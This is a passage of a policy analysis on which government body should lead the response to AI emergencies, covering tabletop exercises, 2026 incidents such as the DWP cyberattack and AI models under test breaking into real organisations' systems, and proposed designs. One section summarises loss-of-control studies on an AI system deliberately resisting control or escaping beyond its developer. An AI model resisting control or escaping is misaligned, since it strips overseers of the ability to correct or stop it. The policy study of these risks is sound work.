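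Players were also unsure what to do after an investigation. Some asked whether the findings had to go through the Attorney General's Chambers before the government could blame anyone. In a real emergency, this uncertainty could stall the response while investigators held the evidence and waited for legal advice.

ISIS Malaysia offers two explanations for the lack of coordination. The agencies may have had no working relationships or protocols, or the players may have thought the game required them to stay in role. Only the first would be a serious warning about Malaysia's readiness. The Canadian exercise makes the first explanation somewhat more believable. The Logic's *Major federal cybersecurity exercise found big problems with teamwork, communication, preparedness* reports that participants in what appears to be that exercise rarely communicated and had trouble working with the authorities.

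The Malaysian organisers acknowledged a flaw in their exercise that stalled the players' response. The situation reports did not reflect players' decisions, so players who had opened investigations in the first phase dropped them in the second when no results arrived. The organisers also found that players became absorbed in the scenario only late in the second phase, and recommended a full day next time.

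The table sets out what the published accounts record about the lead and about missing information.

| Exercise | Who led | Dispute over the lead | Information players lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Whom to contact |
| Smith and colleagues | Facilitator, by design | None recorded | Who attacked, and what might come next |
| Shenk and colleagues | Not in summary | Not in summary | Early warning of biological threats |
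| Shamir and colleagues | Not in summary | Not in summary | Whether it was a national crisis, and how risky the model was |
| ISIS Malaysia | National Security Council as escalation point | None recorded | What to do after an investigation |

None of them gives a time for settling who led, which is the figure that would be most useful for comparison with WannaCry.

### What organisers have left out

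The scenarios in these exercises mostly involve attackers, escaped agents or a dangerous virus. None involves a bad update to a model that banks and hospitals share, even though the choice of lead agency is least obvious in that case. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* does describe an exercise about an ordinary public service.

G7 finance ministers approved tabletop drills on advanced AI in October 2026, Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*. Officials had not set a date when Japan's finance minister announced the plan, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The drills could show how seven finance ministries would work together. Unless health and energy officials are invited too, the drills will reveal little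 about who should lead when an attack on banks also closes hospitals.

RAND's format largely leaves out whether anyone has the legal power to carry out the group's advice. The Future Society works on that question with federal officials, congressional staff, state agencies and their counterparts across the Atlantic, testing how existing AI laws would hold up in a national security crisis. The public description of this work gives no dates, players or results, so it is not yet evidence about who would lead. The Future Society (2026) reports that it also brought more than 140 people to London in December 2025 for a roundtable that covered joint action on AI, but people at a conference do not have to make decisions under pressure.

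Some governments have used scenarios to think about longer-term AI policy. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day session on possible AI futures in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for testing policy in July 2026 (Aldane 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). This work can improve policy, but it doesn't establish whom a duty officer should call in an emergency.

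British ministers have said less in public about rehearsing a response. In February 2026, an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan's written answer described AISI's research but did not name a lead body or an exercise. In October, the Cabinet Office announced its work on incidents involving AI agents and did not mention an exercise either.

### How much an exercise can prove

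The best argument for exercises is that they are the only direct way to test a plan before an emergency. An afternoon's exercise with a few hospitals might have revealed the rival claims to lead the NHS response before WannaCry did. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that agencies need realistic, military-style cyber security exercises to find weaknesses that checklists miss. Somani and colleagues want AI developers to hold regular exercises too.

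Failure in an exercise is usually more informative than success. Officials who cannot work out in a quiet conference room who is in charge are unlikely to do better in a real emergency, but they may agree quickly in an exercise because no one's patients, budget or career is at risk. The Malaysian exercise is a reminder to check first whether the game itself caused the failure.

Because there were only four, RAND's runs would also be weak evidence of agreement about who leads even if the players had been free to choose their own lead. If disputes over the lead broke out in a quarter of real meetings, the chance of seeing none in four independent runs would be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. If they broke out in half of real meetings, the chance would still be about 6 per cent.

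The players are not a random sample either. RAND looked for people who worked on AI policy or national security, or had shown an interest in AI, and added others whom those people recommended. This method would probably leave out people such as the night manager of an ambulance service.

It is also unclear how closely published exercises resemble those that governments keep secret. Officials have a good reason for secrecy, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but secrecy also spares them embarrassment. Governments can publish unflattering findings, as Canada did in its after-action report.

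A better test of leadership would begin with unexplained errors in several industries and no appointed lead. The players would include sector regulators, local responders and the model's developer, and the organisers would time how quickly the players agreed on who could ask the developer to withdraw the model. Other groups would face the same scenario with a lead named in advance. If those groups were no faster, naming a lead on paper would look much less valuable.

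## The AI incidents of 2026 and who took charge

Governments faced parts of that test in real incidents in 2026. In November, Britain's biggest-spending ministry closed its benefits and pensions websites in response to attackers who probably used AI. Over the summer, AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests by the models' developers. In one week of November, a series of American systems failed, from air traffic communications to online banking, which made people wonder whether someone was attacking them all. The public evidence consists mostly of press notices, ministers' answers and news reports, so it shows who spoke publicly more clearly than who made the decisions.

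### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits in Britain. It detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). At 8:11 the next morning, DWP (2026) announced that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution. It was already working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates cyber defence across departments.

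The closed services included the portals for the state pension, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit), according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not reach their online accounts, but the department kept making about 2.5 million payments a day.

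In a written answer to an MP (UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026), the department credited "well-rehearsed plans". Self-employed claimants normally report their earnings online each month, so staff asked them to come to a jobcentre or took the figures by phone. The department also moved 1,400 staff to answering calls and promised to backdate new claims where appropriate, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), which draws on reports in The Register. These steps support the argument for keeping the department that knows the subject in charge, because a central crisis team could not easily have worked out which claimants would miss a payment if they failed to report their earnings.

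Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, while the pension and disability services stayed down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that the department had warned claimants that access might be intermittent at first.

### The lead on paper and in practice

Britain has a framework specifically for cyber incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre coordinates and manages the government's response to a major incident, but the Cabinet Office's National Security Secretariat leads if it is a national cyber emergency. The Cabinet Office described this division to MPs in April, in an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

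It is unclear which category the DWP attack fell into. The department closed its own services, arranged the workarounds and made most of the public statements until Monday, while the two cyber centres helped to investigate. The National Cyber Security Centre presumably coordinated the other departments, as the framework requires, but this is not documented. Someone had apparently checked those departments by Friday, when the Prime Minister's office said there was no evidence that a "malicious actor" had targeted any of them.

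It is also unclear whether COBR met. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention a meeting in its account of 30 November, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because governments do not announce every meeting. There may have been little need for one, because a single department owned the affected services and could still pay people, although the disruption was nationwide, which is one of the handbook's rough thresholds for convening COBR.

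The department could also take charge before knowing the cause. It called the event only a "cyber incident" on Friday and confirmed a deliberate attack on Saturday. If the choice of lead agency had depended on whether the cause was malicious, as it does for satellites, the government might have had to switch agencies over the weekend.

### Who decided that AI was involved?

On Monday 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" that the attackers had used AI tools. He went further in the same answer, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reported these remarks alongside the government's other, more cautious statements that day. The table shows how the official account developed.

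| Date | Speaker | Description of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November | DWP | A cyber incident |
| 28 November | DWP | A deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access |
| 29 November | DWP, in its updated notice | No mention of AI |
| 30 November | Prime Minister, to MPs | The evidence indicates AI tools, then "confirming" |
| 30 November | Prime Minister's Office | The speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools |
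| 30 November | Work and Pensions Secretary Pat McFadden | "We believe" AI tools enabled it |

According to Martin, the government had not named the agency that made the assessment. The National Cyber Security Centre is the most likely source because it was investigating and has access to secret intelligence, but that is a guess. AISI could also have contributed. Ministers had not explained whether AI helped human hackers or an AI agent carried out the attack.

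The difference between "suggested" and "confirming" probably changed nothing for claimants, who needed to know how to get paid, but it could matter a great deal in an attack on several sectors. If the Treasury heard that AI agents were definitely responsible while the health ministry heard only that they might be, the two could take different precautions. Speed is also ambiguous evidence of AI use, because ordinary automated tools can help attackers move quickly too. Outsiders can't judge whether an attack's speed points to AI without knowing what the attackers did.

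Canada made a similar claim more cautiously on the same day. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer wrote that unauthorised activity on government networks "appears to be" the work of people using AI-enabled tools. The Canadian foreign ministry had first detected activity on 25 November in its import and export permit system, which the government took offline until 28 November. KBY Technologies points out that neither government has published technical evidence. If the same attackers were behind both cases, British and Canadian investigators would each have had part of the evidence.

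### The investigations that followed

The Prime Minister ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. He also wanted the DWP to arrange an expert-led review that other departments could learn from, and told the Cabinet Secretary to have every department's cyber defences checked quickly. McFadden described three reviews, probably the same ones, in somewhat different terms. He said the government's chief information security officer would examine the attack and the department's handling of it.

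Giving that job to someone outside the DWP is sensible, since a department has reason to judge its own response kindly. That objection applies more to the expert-led review, because the DWP is responsible for taking it forward. McFadden's opposition counterpart pointed out that the department's annual report had already listed cyber security as a high risk. McFadden would not promise to disclose the attack's full scope, origin and cost, saying that too much detail could help future attackers. By 3 December the department had not estimated the cost, according to a separate written answer published by UK Parliament.

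The reviews could examine whether July's reorganisation affected the response. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025) shows that in December 2025 a minister in the technology department, DSIT, was answering MPs' questions about how departments must handle cyber incidents. Seven months later Burnham abolished DSIT and gave its cyber security minister, Liz Lloyd, junior posts in the culture and business departments, according to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026). Neither Martin nor the Prime Minister's Office links that change to the attack, but a department under attack might reasonably have been unsure which minister to call.

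### Break-ins by models under test

In each of the summer's break-ins, the organisation whose software had caused the incident also knew the most about it. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also disclosed cases, and OpenAI had made a similar disclosure that summer.

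A disclosure date shows when the public learned of a break-in, but the victim may have learned of it long before or only afterward. The best-documented notice concerns a much less serious event, the false murder tip in Philadelphia, where the police knew nothing until Anthropic told them 81 days later. A victim that does not know about a break-in cannot ask for help, so a lead agency would have depended on the developer to tell it about the incident.

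The clearest response from a public authority came from the European Commission, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic a series of questions about whether they had obeyed the law. A lead agency would have had different jobs, such as making sure every victim knew what to look for and asking other developers to check their own test systems immediately. No agency is publicly known to have taken on those jobs for all the companies.

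American rules help explain why. The federal cyber directive names lead agencies only for "significant" incidents, and a break-in that did little damage probably wouldn't qualify. The California and New York reporting laws probably didn't apply either, and CISA's general reporting rule was still a draft. These rules may therefore not have required the companies to tell an American agency, although other laws on hacking or data breaches might have applied.

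There was also no obvious offender for the FBI to pursue. A developer whose model breaks into a stranger's network could be negligent, unlucky or both, and investigators would need the developer's logs to tell. They would also need its continued help to stop the model from doing it again. The developer might help less if an agency treated it as a suspect from the start, but an agency that treated it as a partner might fail to preserve evidence.

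The public learned about a shared type of failure one company at a time. It is unclear from the dates whether a lead agency could have prevented the later cases by ordering an industry-wide check after the first disclosure. Some of the later disclosures may have come from companies that checked their old records because of the first one, in which case the break-ins had already happened.

### A week of American outages

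Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) compiled the failures for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The explanations in the table come from the organisations themselves, except where it names another source.

| Date in November | System | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft 365 | A server upgrade failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix |
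| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affected internal hardware |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 | National Security Agency's network for classified messages | Routine maintenance, or security patching according to the director of national intelligence |

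The aviation failure grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Each organisation repaired its own system, and there was little reason for a single agency to direct them all, since an expert in airline communications could not have helped JPMorgan.

Somebody did have to look across all the organisations to find out whether the failures were connected. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that they were, or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them. The companies also reported no evidence of a link. It is less clear which agency compared the failures, what records it examined or how long it took. The simplest explanation is that officials collected each owner's diagnosis and found no common attacker. CISA or the National Cyber Director could have done that, but both of these points are inferences.

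"Linked" is also ambiguous, because the outages could have shared a cause without sharing an attacker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems did not "come back up" properly after staff patched them in response to an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped to find the flaws behind that alert. The NSA's explanation, scheduled routine maintenance, is compatible with Clayton's, because installing a patch can be maintenance. But someone who read only the NSA's explanation would not learn that the outage had anything to do with AI.

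Microsoft ruled out AI and AI agents as the source of its outage. It did not say why it had begun installing the network fix during the summer, and there is no public evidence that the fix was also a response to newly found flaws. If it was, two of the seven failures would have had a similar origin.

It is hard to tell from the number of failures alone whether they were a coincidence. If outages this prominent happen independently and average one a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week is about 1 in 12,000, which would make a common cause look likely. If they instead average three a week, the chance is about 1 in 30, and such a week should occur about every seven months. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a prominent outage, and journalists probably reported Marriott's sign-in trouble only because other systems had failed first.

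Even the date of the Microsoft outage took time to establish. On 19 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues placed it "late last week", but in their update six days later they gave 11 November, a Wednesday. An investigator checking whether one failure set off another would need times to the minute, from logs that seven organisations had kept in different ways.

The update also reported a real cyberattack, on an unclassified CIA system. The attack came to light through the press and an anonymous source about a week after the administration's reassurance. It was not clear who was responsible, and the breach does not show that anyone had attacked the seven systems in the table. But it would have made the reassurance harder to repeat without explaining what it covered.

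Clayton's account also suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for judging which software updates could wait for a weekend. On 17 November US cyber authorities urged organisations to install another urgent update, this time for Java, a programming language common in large companies. Patching quickly is usually good advice, but if AI keeps finding serious flaws, organisations will have to make many hurried changes to critical systems. The Treasury's clearinghouse coordinates the repair of software flaws, so it might be the right body to decide which updates can wait. It would need advice from the people who run hospitals and airports, who know when their systems are busiest.

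### Comparing the three episodes

| | DWP attack | Break-ins during tests | American outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted as lead | DWP, with two cyber centres | Each developer (inferred) | Each system's owner |
| Time until the government publicly named a lead | No public naming found, but DWP was visibly acting by the next morning | No public naming found | No public naming found |
| Differing official statements | How strong the evidence of AI was | None clear between public bodies | Why the NSA's network failed |
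| Work still open or without a clear owner | Restoring services, finding the cause, checking for stolen data | Checking all developers' tests (inferred) | Comparing the failures, pacing urgent updates (inferred) |

The owner of the affected system led by default in two of the episodes, and this seems to have worked reasonably well. The DWP posted a public notice within about half a day of detecting the attack, whereas during WannaCry the NHS took more than five and a half hours just to decide who would lead. The comparison is slightly unfair to the NHS, which had to choose between two national bodies and reach hundreds of local organisations, while the DWP was one department dealing with its own computers.

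The test break-ins don't fit the pattern well. At least two organisations have to handle a break-in, the one that ran the model and the one whose computers it entered, and the first has an interest in how much the second finds out. If any of the three episodes needed a public body to take charge early, it was probably the break-ins, even though they caused far less visible disruption than the grounding of flights.

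None of the accounts describes a quarrel over who should lead, but it is too early to conclude that there wasn't one. Ministers and press officers had little reason to mention an argument between the DWP and the National Cyber Security Centre while services were still down. The public learned about the confusion during WannaCry largely from auditors, months after the attack.

### Why a larger event could go differently

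None of the three episodes required the decisions that most need a lead agency. No minister had to decide whether hospitals or banks should get a scarce team of engineers first, and nobody had to order a developer to withdraw a model that other organisations depended on. The outages came closest to affecting several sectors at once, but they were repaired separately. None of the episodes involved a faulty shared model, the hardest of the four shocks to assign to an agency.

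The DWP's response also used resources that would run out in a wider attack. It could move 1,400 people to the phones because it has a very large staff, and it could call on two cyber centres that were not publicly known to be helping another ministry with a similar attack. If the attackers had also shut down the tax authority and the booking systems of 50 hospitals that Thursday night, each organisation might still have looked after its own users well, but the National Cyber Security Centre would have had to choose whom to help first. Someone would also have had to decide whether this was now a national cyber emergency, in which case the lead would pass to the National Security Secretariat. A secretariat, a cyber centre and at least three departments would then have had a claim to lead part of the response, and the events of November don't show how quickly they would have agreed.

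## Proposals: a new AI emergency body or a role for existing ones

Experts have made many proposals for AI emergencies since 2024, but few name the body that should lead. A government has four options. It could create a new body for AI emergencies, make its AI testing institute the lead, add AI to its existing emergency plans, or have a central office choose a lead for each emergency.

### A new AI emergency body

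The law creating a new body could give it powers designed for AI emergencies, such as demanding logs at any hour and ordering a developer to withdraw a model. The body would also have no industry of its own to favour, whereas a finance ministry worries most about banks.

Even so, few experts have clearly asked for a new body that would take command. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested an AI emergency preparedness office, mainly for planning and coordination. That September, an international group that included the computer scientist Andrew Yao called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* describes an American plan that included an AI regulatory agency for long-term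 risks. For incidents, however, the plan relied on interagency working groups, staff training and a contingency plan.

A new body could easily become one more agency claiming the lead, since the National Security Council, the National Cyber Director, CISA, the FBI and the Super Intelligence Force would all still exist in Washington. In Diekmann's game, each extra body that could act gives the others another reason to wait. Supporters can reply that the founding law could make the new body the only one that deals with the developer. That would settle who handles an important part of the response, but someone else would still have to look after the hospitals and banks.

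The objection that new bodies take time is harder to answer. CAISI was itself new in November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and three years later it had no permanent head. If a government needs two years to get a new body ready and the chance of a serious AI emergency is 20 per cent a year, the probability that an emergency comes first is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but the danger of an emergency during a reorganisation is real. Hurricane Katrina struck four months after the United States had moved its federal lead to Homeland Security, and Britain's list of lead departments still named the technology department four months after the government announced that department's abolition.

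### The case for making CAISI the lead

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) makes a detailed case for using a testing institute, CAISI, instead. The report, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government designate CAISI its "interagency lead for AI risks".

Their main reason is that few people understand the most advanced models, so it makes sense to concentrate those experts in one place, even though every agency will need to know something about AI. The White House's 2025 AI plan had already asked CAISI to work with other agencies on testing models for national security risks. Some of those tests require classified data and weapons specialists, which companies lack.

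CAISI also has working relationships with the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against misuse. Anthropic added that the two institutes had strengthened its monitoring and response procedures. Engineers who have already worked together on such problems should find it easier to cooperate in an emergency.

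The last reason is early warning. The abilities of the best American models tend to appear soon afterwards in cheaper, foreign or openly published ones. An institute that tests the best models can therefore tell other agencies what criminals may soon be able to do.

The role Egan and colleagues propose is smaller than its title suggests, because they would leave much of the response to CISA's playbooks, with advice from CAISI and the companies. The White House's science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a separate working group to coordinate the agencies and list the legal powers available in each scenario. The group would be modeled on the existing Cyber Response Group, which meets both during and between crises. CAISI would lead on understanding the risks, but the recommendations don't specify who would have the final say in an emergency.

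The same report recommends one new body, a board to investigate serious AI incidents afterwards. It would have full-time members and the power to compel companies to hand over information, both of which the earlier Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. That board completed only three major investigations, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Investigating incidents seems a better job for a new body than emergency command, because a review board can take months to set up without leaving anyone in danger.

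### CAISI's money, powers and turnover

CAISI has become a weaker candidate since November 2025. Its director lost the job in April 2026 within days of starting, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would take over as acting director. Raman still held both jobs in November. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

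CAISI also has very little money. In June, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called its budget figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it substantially, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much bigger institute called CAISI+.

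| Budget | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Egan and colleagues' proposal | $59.2 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| FAS's CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| UK AISI, fiscal year 2026 | $88 million |

The highest salary for AI evaluation in NIST's 2025 budget request was $164,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay about 60 people and leave nothing for computers. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so CAISI could have about 14 people on duty at any hour if it stopped all its other work. It might borrow staff, but good ones are expensive. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work,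 while federal pay is capped at around $250,000.

CAISI cannot give developers orders, and companies share information with it voluntarily. Supporters can point out that it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose export bureau made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 and cited CAISI for the technical assessment. The department therefore has both the testers and a narrow legal power.

However, combining the two may make developers less open with testers, whose findings could then take a product off the market. Egan and colleagues mention reports that lawyers advised one company against working with the government on weapons-related tests, partly for fear of regulation. If CAISI became an enforcer, it could lose some of the access that makes it useful.

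CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports in June that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. By November it had stopped, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. In an emergency, a hospital deciding whether to trust CAISI's advice would have little published work to judge it by.

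The most serious objection to this design is that testers have no experience keeping hospitals open or getting payments to people, and more money would not fix that quickly. The best reply is to give CAISI a smaller job. Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, CAISI+ would send emergency assessments directly to the president and the National Security Council. Decision-makers would then hear from the people who understand the model, while another body ran the response.

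### Who should lead if people lose control of an AI system

Two studies of how to manage loss of control over AI name no lead agency, although such an emergency seems the strongest case for putting an AI specialist in the lead.

Somani and colleagues, in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, propose dividing the work instead. Governments and developers would agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, and developers would write their own procedures for raising the alarm. Developers, AI institutes and government departments would also improve their coordination. This is sensible preparation, but it would leave nobody to settle disagreements during an emergency.

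Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, focuses more on who authorises the response. In the mildest cases, a developer could stop the system without outside help. If an AI system deliberately resists control, officials would need approval from higher levels of government for more disruptive measures. Only the highest political authority should approve shutting down critical infrastructure, because that could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. If the cause is accidental, automatic safeguards could act without waiting for approval, as trading halts do on stock exchanges. Someone would still have to set the triggers in advance and presumably decide when to switch the affected systems back on.

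This approach gives each decision to someone with enough authority to make it. But it could require changing leaders several times in a fast emergency, and the American Covid-19 response showed how easily staff lose track of such changes.

Gruetzemacher also argues that, without significant new regulation, only developers could probably stop a deliberate escape before it spreads beyond their own facilities. If so, naming a lead agency will make little difference at the start unless developers are required to alert it. In the United States, Homeland Security is responsible for preparing society for major shutdowns, but he notes that the public cannot tell whether its plans would still work if infrastructure failed nationwide. He is also unsure which organisation could manage the separate task of securing critical systems so thoroughly that people could always regain control.

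Neither study covers a bad update to a shared model that remains under its developer's control, and Gruetzemacher also leaves out detection and most of the international questions. The studies are therefore too narrow for their omission of a lead agency to be evidence that governments can do without one.

### China: AI on a national list

China has gone further than most countries in adding AI to its existing emergency plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a subject for public monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are considering AI disasters on the scale of major natural disasters.

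The listing brings AI into a system that officials already know. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee published guidelines that apply those four phases to generative AI services, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Agreed severity levels could save time, since officials in the European exercises run by RAND Europe and its partners spent part of the game debating whether they had a national crisis.

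But as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the listing covers watching for trouble but not who leads the response. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the most plausible candidate, though this is an inference. Since 2023 it has required providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so it should know the companies. It would be a less obvious choice if the main problem were patients arriving at the wrong clinics.

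The guidelines also mostly cover what companies should do. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped, and note that its current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their proposal focuses on prevention, with developers committing in advance to extra safety measures if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

### Australia: a framework with no place for AI

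Australia's crisis framework assigns leaders by type of hazard, much as Britain's list does. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) that AI does not fit any of the hazards cleanly. The closest is a cyber incident, for which the cyber security minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. But an event counts as a cyber incident only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, and a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon may not affect any of these.

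Under one proposal, the government would make AI a separate category with its own crisis plan. The plan would set out who can authorise steps such as restricting a model or restoring an earlier version. Officials would get to know developers, data centre operators and AI specialists beforehand and rehearse with them. The government would also check whether its critical infrastructure law covers the companies that run advanced models.

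The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 commits it to handling AI incidents under the existing framework while it assesses how possible AI harms fit. This is reasonable if the assessment leads it to name a minister for each kind of harm. Otherwise, officials could default to the cyber arrangements simply because those are the closest available.

Grundy and Sadler don't say which minister should lead on the new category. The choice would be difficult because their definition of an AI crisis covers biological weapons, manipulated financial markets and self-copying models, and no minister is the obvious lead for all three. The category also has a second limit, which is that it helps only when officials know AI is involved. If they see only rejected card payments, they will probably call the finance ministry.

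The usual objection to relying on existing bodies is that they lack AI expertise. Labrador's *Building AI Surge Capacity* partly answers this for the United States. It proposes that the government keep a reserve of technical experts who already have security clearance and can be called up in a crisis, and sign contracts in advance for immediate help. A health ministry could then lead the response with borrowed engineers. But many of the best candidates would work for AI companies, which might need them in the same emergency, and some would be judging their own employer's model.

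### A central office that chooses the lead

In the remaining design, a central office brings everyone together, runs the response temporarily and advises on who should take over, much as Britain does when no department is the clear choice to lead. The advantage is that nobody has to guess in advance which kind of AI emergency will happen.

The Super Intelligence Force could become an office of this kind. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the four-member team, which coordinates Washington's work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Four people could agree quickly, but they would depend on other agencies for almost everything else. An intelligence chief is also a more natural choice to coordinate the response to a foreign attack than to a faulty hospital booking system.

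A central office can call a meeting quickly and still fail to give an agency what it needs. After the release of Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in 2026, the White House assembled an interagency task force within days, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. But CISA, which defends hospitals and power companies, still lacked access to the model weeks later, according to IFP, a think tank that sees CAISI as the natural centre for such work.

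Choosing a lead after the emergency has begun also takes time. During WannaCry, health officials took more than five and a half hours to choose between just two bodies. Under this design, the central office leads from the first minute. That avoids the delay if the office is allowed to take a few urgent steps itself and has a deadline for handing over, which Britain's rule does not set.

### How the designs compare

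The entries in this table are judgements and assume a government acting in 2027 with roughly the bodies it has now.

| | New body | Testing institute as lead | AI in existing plans | Central office chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to build, then possibly fast | Fast on the model, slow elsewhere | Fast if the type of emergency is clear | Fast to convene, slower to hand over |
| Technical knowledge | Good if it can recruit | Best | Weak without borrowed experts | Borrowed |
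| Legal power | Whatever its law provides | Little or none of its own | Existing powers, often not over developers | Depends on the chosen lead |
| Reach across sectors | Weak at first | Weak | Good within each sector | Best |
| Accountability | Clear if one minister answers for it | Weak in the US, better with a statute | Clear, with a named minister | Can blur between the office and the lead |
| Cost of reorganisation | High | Moderate | Low | Low |

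No design is best on every measure, and the ranking depends on the emergency. A testing institute looks strongest when a model has escaped and responders urgently need to know what it can do, but much weaker when engineers have already found the bad update and the remaining work is rebooking patients. A central office is most useful in the first hours, while nobody knows the cause.

A lack of legal power is the easiest weakness to fix, because a legislature can give the same power to any of the four. If ministers could order a developer to withdraw a model, an existing department could use that power as effectively as a new one. Reach across sectors is harder to create, because a health ministry's knowledge of its hospitals comes from years of dealing with them. This favours adding AI to existing plans over creating a new body, at least for emergencies that mostly harm ordinary services.

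Amending an existing plan is also cheaper. Naming a lead and a deputy in it takes officials' time and some argument between departments, whereas CAISI+ could cost $222 million to $430 million in its first year if the government paid the whole set-up cost then. But amending a plan is also the easiest option to do badly, because a department could accept the title and change one line in a document without ever hiring an engineer.

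A government can also combine the designs. Egan and colleagues propose using CAISI for technical knowledge, CISA's playbooks for the response and a White House group for coordination. This could work well if the three have a written rule for settling disagreements. For example, CAISI's testers might want to take a model offline immediately while CISA wants to keep it online for hospitals until morning, and the White House group might not be due to meet until nine.
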